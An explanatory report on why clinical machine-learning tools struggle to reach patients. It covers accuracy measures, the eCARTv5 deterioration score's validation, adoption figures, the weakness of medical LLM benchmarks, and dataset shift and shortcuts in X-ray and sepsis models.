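# Barriers to clinical deployment of machine learning: reliability, efficiency and explainability

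## What lies between a trained model and a patient?

Clinical machine learning uses models fitted to past medical data in the care of new patients. A model may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, estimate the chance that a patient on a ward will soon need intensive care, or draft the note of a visit. Developers usually present a new model by reporting its accuracy on stored cases. Before it can help patients, people have to test it at other hospitals, connect it to live records, get permission to sell it where the law requires that, and put its output in front of a nurse or doctor who has time to act. After that, someone has to notice when it stops working. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Deploying clinical machine learning?* that relatively few applications had reached large-scale clinical use despite the investment in the field. Adoption has grown a great deal since then. People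 who build, buy or regulate these tools need to know which requirements beyond accuracy matter and what evidence supports each.

### Three kinds of model

An image classifier takes the pixels of a scan, slide or photograph and returns a score for each finding it is trained to detect, such as a tumour. Developers train it on images that specialists have labelled. Breast screening is a typical use. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), which reports on a review of the field by a Stanford and Harvard research network, describes a German study in which radiologists could choose to consult an AI system while reading mammograms. Radiologists with that option found more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

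A risk score uses entries in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that stores patient data, to estimate how likely an event is. For example, AgileMD's eCARTv5 combines vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes to estimate how likely an adult on a general ward is to die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Hospitals had such scores long before machine learning. Staff can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by hand from a few vital signs.

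A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as an answer, a summary or a clinical note. In Kenya, Penda Health and OpenAI ran an LLM in the background during urgent-care visits to review them. Handler reports that it reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients.

Classifiers and risk scores produce a number, which an evaluator can compare with an outcome such as a biopsy result or a death. Free text can't be checked this way. A drafted note can omit an important drug even if every sentence in it is correct, so evaluators of language models must first decide what counts as a good answer. The measures below apply directly only to yes-or-no outputs and rankings.

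### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Neither gives the clinician who has just received an alert what she most wants to know, which is how likely it is that this flagged patient is sick. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all tested patients who have it:

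PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Two clinics might each use a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients, with the condition fairly common in one clinic and rare in the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 70 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 56 | 8 |
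| Missed | 14 | 2 |
| Patients without the condition | 930 | 990 |
| False alarms | 93 | 99 |
| PPV | 56 of 149, about 38% | 8 of 107, about 7% |

The test is the same in both columns, but thirteen out of fourteen alerts are false in the second clinic because it has fewer sick patients to find and slightly more healthy ones to flag by mistake. A higher proportion of sick patients has the opposite effect. If a developer assembles a test set in which half the patients are sick, the same test yields 400 true alerts and 50 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 89%. Screening clinics won't see a PPV that high because far fewer of their patients are sick.

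Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only after someone chooses the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUROC compares one sick patient with one healthy patient at a time, it does not depend on prevalence. This makes it useful for comparing models across hospitals, but it can't be used alone to work out how many false alarms a ward will get. The AUROC also measures only ranking, so halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

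### One tool from training to monitoring

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how a risk score gets from data to a product in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Some of them work for AgileMD, which is a potential conflict of interest. They trained the model on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals between 2006 and 2022. They cut each stay into eight-hour blocks and paired 97 variables known at the start of a block with what happened during it. Deterioration is rare, so they discarded uneventful blocks until half of the remaining blocks ended in death or a transfer to intensive care. They then fitted a gradient-boosted model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

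Projects can fail this early because they lack data or aim at the wrong problem. Lu and colleagues interviewed machine learning scientists, doctors and others who had built commercial tools at two Boston hospitals. The interviewees said that having several specialists label the same cases is costly, and that those specialists often disagree. Lu and colleagues also observed that researchers tend to target critical diseases, although clinicians would be more grateful for relief from a tedious routine task.

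The next step is an internal test. Churpek and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, fitted the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They kept the settings with the highest AUROC. Little is lost if a weak model fails at this point, but a pass shows only that the model works on patients from the hospitals that supplied its data.

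External validation, which tests a model on patients from sites that supplied none of the training data, is harder to pass. For eCARTv5 it covered 1,769,461 admissions to 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The AUROC for deterioration within 24 hours was 0.834, against 0.766 for NEWS and 0.775 for its predecessor, eCARTv2. Results varied by health system, from 0.807 to 0.872. In the largest of the three systems, the published table has eCARTv2 slightly ahead, at 0.812 against 0.807, although the text describes eCARTv5 as best at every hospital. In later data from that system, eCARTv5 led by 0.817 to 0.774. The systems also differed in which data were missing, and a model that relies heavily on a variable will perform worse where staff seldom record it. One system often lacked the data for trends in breathing rate, another lacked some blood counts, and the third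 lacked assessments of mental status.

Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site.

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and hides its output from the people treating them. Churpek and colleagues did this for 205,946 admissions in 2023 and 2024, and the AUROC held up at 0.828. For a large subset of these admissions, they also compared scores computed in real time with scores computed from the stored record. The AUROC was 0.817 on the live feed and 0.825 on the stored record. Staff correct mistyped values and backdate some vital signs they enter late, so the stored record is cleaner than the data available during care. The loss was small in this case, but it could make a model useless if the model depends on something clinicians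 write down only after they have recognised the problem.

The FDA cleared eCARTv5 on 21 June 2024. According to the clearance file, which the firm Innolitics reproduces in *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* (2024), the agency found the product "substantially equivalent" to CLEWICU, an existing program that predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in intensive care. The supporting evidence consisted of the two accuracy studies and a usability assessment, with no trial of whether patients did better. The FDA has not cleared eCARTv5 for children, intensive care or outpatient clinics, according to the maker's entry in a public registry of health AI products, CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*.

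Installation can still stall after clearance. The hospital must supply a connection to its EHR and the data interfaces. eCARTv5 uses only values that a health professional has confirmed, so late charting delays its scores. Lu and colleagues attribute much of the cost of integration to poor support for common data standards, which hospitals often forget to ask for when they buy software.

Once the tool is in use, its PPV affects staff workload. Staff see a score from 0 to 100, with default thresholds at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. In the silent trial, death or transfer followed within 24 hours of only 1.3% of scores. At the moderate threshold, sensitivity was 48.8% and specificity 93.3%, which gives a PPV of 8.9%, so about ten of every eleven flagged scores were not followed by death or transfer within 24 hours. At the high-risk threshold, PPV rose to 14.2%, but sensitivity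 fell to 33.7%. These percentages count scores, and a single stay produces dozens, so the share of flagged patients who deteriorate will differ. The older tools were no better. In the external validation, NEWS caught about as many deteriorations at its own moderate threshold, with a PPV of 5.4% against 9.0% for eCARTv5. PPV is low for any such score because deterioration is rare.

Even a correct alert may not improve a patient's outcome. Churpek and colleagues point out that outcomes improve only if the score prompts a lifesaving action and the event was preventable. They could not establish either condition from their accuracy study. Clinicians may also ignore the tool, for reasons that often have little to do with its accuracy.

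Monitoring has to continue for as long as a model is in use, because patient populations change, hospitals replace equipment, and vendors update software. Lu and colleagues also describe a simpler failure, in which the network drops, no result arrives, and a doctor used to having one waits for it, believing it is still in the queue. They knew of no standard mechanism for reporting a missing output.

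### Authorised, bought and used

Figures for the spread of medical AI often do not distinguish between permission to sell a tool, a hospital's decision to acquire it, and its use in care.

The usual source on authorisation is the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counts 1,451 entries at the end of 2025, 76% of them in radiology, and 1,614 after the update of 4 September 2026. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices. Inclusion on the list is also weak evidence of benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every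 device cleared by early December 2025 and could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

Purchases are harder to count because surveys tend to ask about adoption in general. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a 2026 poll of executives at 120 US health systems, in which 75% had at least one AI application running, up from 59% a year earlier. These applications include software for billing and other office work.

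The best figures for predictive models come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of a national hospital survey. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. The share was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Of the hospitals with such models, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of them after installation, and 58% did so for all or most. A hospital counts as a user even if it has only one model in one department, so the 71% doesn't show how many nurses and doctors act on the output.

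The models a hospital uses seem to depend a good deal on what its electronic health record (EHR) system offers. Four in five of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR vendor, but a convenient model is not necessarily accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, some of whose developers were on the study team, performed best, but NEWS, which does not use AI, outperformed the Deterioration Index from Epic, a major EHR vendor. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was one hour for Epic's index and eight hours for NEWS.

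Some hospitals have installed language models. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their electronic health records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The main surveys of physicians ask about "AI" without separating out language models, though the most common tasks are clearly ones that language models do. The summary of the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* puts professional use of AI at over 80%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% reported at least one actual use. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

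*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported the newest figure in November. More than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online physician network, used AI every day, increasingly for clinical questions as well as paperwork. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* quotes 74% from a Doximity report in March, but the difference probably reflects a different question or sample rather than a real fall. EMARKETER also states that about two-thirds of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. This is the closest figure to a count of physicians who use language models.

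Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that no device on the FDA's list used a language model as of September 2026. Handler notes that doctors who use OpenEvidence often bypass their hospital's IT department. A tool adopted this way can be in daily use before the hospital has tested it on any of its own patients.

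## Why does a high benchmark score say little about clinical performance?

A doctor who starts using a language model without her hospital's involvement has little to judge it by except published test scores. Most of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run any model on them and compare the results. The best known in medicine is MedQA, which takes its multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) cites a MedQA score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model. OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the licensing exam in the summer of 2025 (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*).

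Models answer such questions well, but it is less clear what else they can do. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) want benchmark makers to check empirically for construct validity, a term from psychological testing that means a test measures the ability it is supposed to stand for. Even for people, a licensing exam is only part of the evidence. Candidates have also spent years with patients under supervision, so the exam doesn't have to cover everything their supervisors have watched them do, but a model that passes the exam has no such record.

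### How a score and a skill come apart

Models learn from web text, which includes many benchmark questions with their answers. A model trained on a question may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Outsiders can rarely check for this problem, known as contamination, because developers seldom publish their training data. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, drew up a 46-item checklist for medical benchmarks. Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, report that of 53 benchmarks assessed with the checklist, 92% did not address contamination and 96% did not test how a model handles uncertainty.

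Benchmark scores also give a hospital almost no help in choosing between models that all score highly. When the leading models all answer about 95% of the questions correctly, their scores differ by only a handful of questions, and a few mistakes in the answer key can affect the comparison as much as real differences in ability.

The writer of an exam question does much of the doctor's work in advance by picking out the symptoms and test results that matter, leaving out most of the rest, and putting the right diagnosis among the options. On a ward, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which diagnostic performance on real hospital cases was up to 15% lower than performance on exams. Mass General Brigham's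 *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* similarly reports that, in a study of 21 models, the chatbots were getting better at diagnosis from complete information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) examines benchmarks that pair a medical image with a written case. Models could often guess the answer with key inputs removed, and small changes to the prompt could change their answers. One set of questions, drawn from the journal JAMA, could be solved from the text without the images, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

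Evaluators also often measure a proxy, such as a clinician's opinion of an answer, because the outcome they care about is slow or expensive to observe. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. Advice from a language model led the workers to rethink their test orders and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes written with its help, but it did not make them better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluator who relied only on the workers' opinions would have judged the tool a success.

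### Replacing exam questions with medical records

Only 5% of the evaluations in one review of health-care language models used real patient data, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* An obvious remedy is to build a benchmark from clinical text, as Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) did in *BRIDGE*. They assembled 87 tasks from 59 collections of text in nine languages and ran 95 models on them. Of the tasks, 68 use health records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. A contamination check suggested that most of the tasks were not in the models' training data.

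Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.8 out of 100, when models were given instructions but no worked examples. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on licensing-exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o each scored 44.2. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, and the contrast between 92 and 44.8 was widely reported. Mass General Brigham's press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, attributes both scores to a single model, which does not match the paper. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) went further and reported that even the best model "handled fewer than half of the benchmark's clinical tasks".

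That is a misreading. The overall score is an average over 87 tasks, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks use different metrics. The best results without worked examples varied enormously by type of task:

| Type of task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 70.9 | gpt-oss-120B |
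| Finding medical terms in a note | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Rating how similar two texts are | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B |
| Summarising | 34.7 | Gemma-2-27B-it |
| Extracting events and their details | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor clinical ability. Automatic scoring of free text commonly counts the words an answer shares with a reference, so a sound answer in different words loses marks. When the researchers put five solved cases in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five cases can hardly teach a model much medicine, but they do show it which labels and format the annotators wanted, so the models had probably lost some points for not following those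 conventions. No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows whether a good doctor would score 95 or 60.

So the difference between 92 and 44.8 doesn't measure a gap in clinical skill. BRIDGE's detailed results are more useful than its overall score. A hospital that wants a model to assign billing codes can see that nearly all the models tested were bad at it, including those with excellent exam scores. The benchmark also includes the same set of inference questions in English and in Russian translation, and every model did better in English.

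By April 2026, the public leaderboard for *BRIDGE* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models. Google's gemma-4-31B-it, an open model, led the ranking in which models were given no worked examples, with a score of 46.7. It scored 97 on a task about brain MRI reports and 0 on one that involved producing tumour codes from Spanish records. The highest-placed proprietary models were still Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the ranking gives little idea of what the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

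### What happens when a person does the asking

BRIDGE uses real text, but no one has to act on the model's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study from Oxford, examined what happens when people use LLMs for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Then 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

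When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

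Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, far more often than users included one in their final answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were not much good at telling which, since only 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

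Tests without human participants predicted these results poorly. The team gave the models exam questions on matching topics. The models scored higher on these than with human users in 26 of 30 comparisons, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the human users' results. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

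Raman and colleagues used the Oxford data to estimate how much of the drop from 95% to 34% a better benchmark could have caught. Accuracy fell to 83% when they replaced the doctors' full scenarios with single messages from participants, and to 64% with back-and-forth conversation. A benchmark with patients' own words and several turns could have revealed about 31 of the 61 points. The other 30 depended on what people did with the answers, which no set of stored conversations can show. Raman and colleagues warn that how the 31 points divide between the two changes depends on which change is made first, and that the figures may not apply to other studies.

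The Oxford participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. The three chatbots are also old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap may have narrowed. But exam scores failed to predict results with users, which is a problem with the tests as much as the models, so a higher exam score alone would not show that the gap has narrowed.

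### A test that may have made a chatbot look worse

Unrealistic test conditions can also lower a score. Early in 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Headlines reported that it underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who replied that the test used invented cases and made the model choose one multiple-choice answer after a single message, so it could not ask questions. The underestimates also came from only two clinical scenarios, with roughly 85% from one of them.

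OpenAI then reran the evaluation on the researchers' data and let the model respond freely. In over 80% of the apparently worrying cases, the model asked for more context. In a preprint, a group at Macquarie University similarly found the headline rate "highly contingent on evaluation format" and doubted that it was a stable estimate of how the chatbot behaves in use.

The criticism of the 52% figure seems right. The figure rests on two scenarios and changes too much with the answer format to be a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misjudges emergencies. OpenAI's rerun doesn't supply a better one, though. Asking for more information is sensible, but it isn't yet correct advice, and the user still has to answer. In Raman and colleagues' breakdown of the Oxford data, moving from one message to a conversation lowered accuracy by 19 points. A chatbot that asks good questions may do well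 with a careful user and badly with a frightened one, so neither format gives the error rate in actual use.

### General models against clinical tools

The argument over what benchmarks measure became a commercial dispute in June 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general-purpose models with products made for doctors. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had appeared in a first version the previous December. The published version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference. The general-purpose models scored higher on MedQA and on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created, with scoring criteria from physicians.

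The reviewers objected strongly to the original design, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. An OpenAI model had marked the answers on OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among those tested. Both benchmarks were public, so the general models might have trained on them. The researchers had also queried the general models through programming interfaces but the clinical tools through a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits can affect the answers. They replied that the clinical tools had no programming interface. They replaced the single marker with a panel of three models from different companies, but these still came from companies whose models were being tested.

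They also ran a more convincing test, using 100 questions that clinicians had asked a secure GPT system during routine care at the New York hospital group NYU Langone. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians rated each answer. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62. OpenEvidence scored 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, slightly behind the AI summary in Google's search engine at 3.27. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

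OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, as Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It repeated the reviewers' point about contamination and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to the company, they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and the paper came out after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study because the researchers released only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence had advertised its own perfect exam score a year earlier, which weakens its complaint about benchmarks.

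The contamination objection does not apply to the 100 new questions, which came from private hospital records. But clinicians had chosen to put these questions to a general chatbot, so the sample may include more of what general chatbots do well and fewer of the quick look-ups for which doctors open a reference tool. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such ratings also favour more fluent and conversational systems. OpenEvidence's lowest mark, an average of 2.84 for clarity, is consistent with that.

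Other comparisons of specialised and general models have had mixed results. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company helped to develop and run the data collection and paid the physician raters. One of the journal's reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a separate safety benchmark on which a specialised model scored very slightly higher. In BRIDGE, however, most of the medical models did no better than general ones. For example, Me-LLaMA 70B scored 32.3, while the related general model Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1. But many of those medical models are built on older general ones, and they are not the products that doctors use.

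The *Nature Medicine* study undercuts the assumption that tools labelled as medical necessarily give better answers, but it isn't enough to decide which tool a hospital should buy. Physicians rated some answers about a third of a point higher on a four-point scale, and nobody checked whether those answers would have led to different treatment. The study also did not compare cost, speed or citation quality, as a reviewer complained. A doctor may reasonably prefer a slightly less polished answer if she can check its sources.

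### Good enough for a shortlist

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that models at the top of a benchmark have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. They want developers and hospitals to use benchmarks only to find candidate models, and to justify deployment with other evidence, such as prospective studies.

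The strength of the claim in *Position* changed between versions. In an earlier abstract, the claim was that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". This is a claim about prediction, so a close match between benchmark scores and clinical results would be evidence against it. In the later abstract, the claim is that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness, which could be true even if scores closely matched clinical results.

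Kim and Yoon provide the best-known evidence that benchmark scores have some predictive value. They collected 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. For MedQA, the Spearman correlation was 0.59. This statistic measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so 0.59 is moderate agreement. Medical benchmarks agreed more closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79.

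However, much of what Kim and Yoon call clinical performance is performance on tests. Written case descriptions accounted for 39% of their results, quizzes for 23% and board exams for 16%, and two-thirds of all the results came from multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores correlated best with exam-style results and noticeably less well with patient communication, overall management and extracting information from records. The typical task compared fewer than four models, and the researchers estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. The correlation between benchmark scores and performance in actual care could well be lower than 0.59.

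The figure also covers everything from small open models to GPT-4o, and models are easier to rank correctly when some are plainly weak. A hospital usually chooses among a few strong models with nearly equal scores, where the ranking is least informative. The figure therefore supports using benchmarks to discard poor models, which Zhang and colleagues accept, but gives much less support for choosing a model because it scores a point or two higher.

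Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and clinical performance would not show whether a model is good enough to deploy, because correlation, like the AUROC, measures order rather than level. If a benchmark had ranked the three Oxford chatbots correctly, people would still have done no better with the best of them than with a search engine.

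## Why can a model that works in one hospital fail in another?

A hospital that distrusts benchmarks can look at results from real patients, but those patients were usually treated at other hospitals. The accuracy of eCARTv5 varied modestly between health systems, and other models have lost far more accuracy when moved to a new hospital. This problem is called dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

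### How the data can differ

Let x stand for what a model receives about a patient, such as vital signs or an image. Let y stand for the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. P(x, y) is the probability of each combination of the two at a given hospital, and dataset shift means that this probability differs between training and use. It can be factored in two ways:

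P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome among patients with data x, which is what a risk score tries to estimate.

The mix of patients, P(x), changes when a hospital opens a cancer centre and starts admitting many people with low white-cell counts from chemotherapy. Even if patients with the same input values still have the same risk as before, the model may estimate the new patients' risk badly because it was trained on few like them.

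P(y) is how common the outcome is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis in 2.2% of hospital visits in one US health system and 7.1% in another. Suppose septic patients look the same in both systems, and so do patients without sepsis. A patient with a 20% risk in the second system would then have a risk of about 7% in the first, because a patient's odds of sepsis scale with the overall odds. A model moved from the second system to the first without adjustment would overstate this patient's risk nearly threefold. Its AUROC would stay the same, so a drop in AUROC means something besides prevalence has changed.

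P(y|x) can also change for reasons other than prevalence. An order for a lactate test is a warning sign in a hospital where doctors order the test only when they suspect sepsis, but it has almost no predictive value in a hospital that runs the test on every new arrival.

The same problems can arise within one hospital over time. In early 2020, fever with low oxygen became a sign of COVID-19, a disease that no existing training set contained. A new laboratory machine or a revised treatment protocol can have a similar effect but attract much less attention.

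### Models that recognise the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

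Much of the network's AUROC of 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 on the same test. The network's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. It relied partly on the markers that show left and right on an X-ray.

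Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the model's internal result improved but its Indiana result did not. This experiment is more convincing than the original drop in performance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the 0.815 imprecise.

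The same thing happened with COVID-19 models. Early image collections often took COVID-19 cases from one source and other cases from elsewhere, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined what such models had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made hundreds of slight variations of it, and found that performance dropped on new datasets. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department at the University of Washington, said the models relied on shortcuts rather than genuine pathology. A held-back test set from the same collection can't expose this, because the shortcut works there too.

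### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Health records also contain shortcuts, and the most closely studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of a patient's data with limits on the size of the weights. Epic developed it on data from three health-care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

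In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 septic patients it did flag.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's labels, not to a miscalculation. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Clinicians miss cases, and billing practices vary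 between hospitals and even between departments.

The label a model is trained to predict may be a proxy for the condition itself. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example in *Science* in 2019. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra support, and it predicted future health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

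### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Version 1 also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often suspects an infection, so a model can raise the patient's risk score because of the doctor's own judgement. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They scored version 1 three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

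| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first related test or treatment order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already placed a relevant order before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. A score that rises after that order comes too late to alert anyone.

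The figure of 0.47 probably exaggerates the failure. Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalisation the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far longer to reach a high score by chance. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that cutting off predictions also changes which patients and moments are counted. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 therefore doesn't measure how much the model's performance depended on clinicians.

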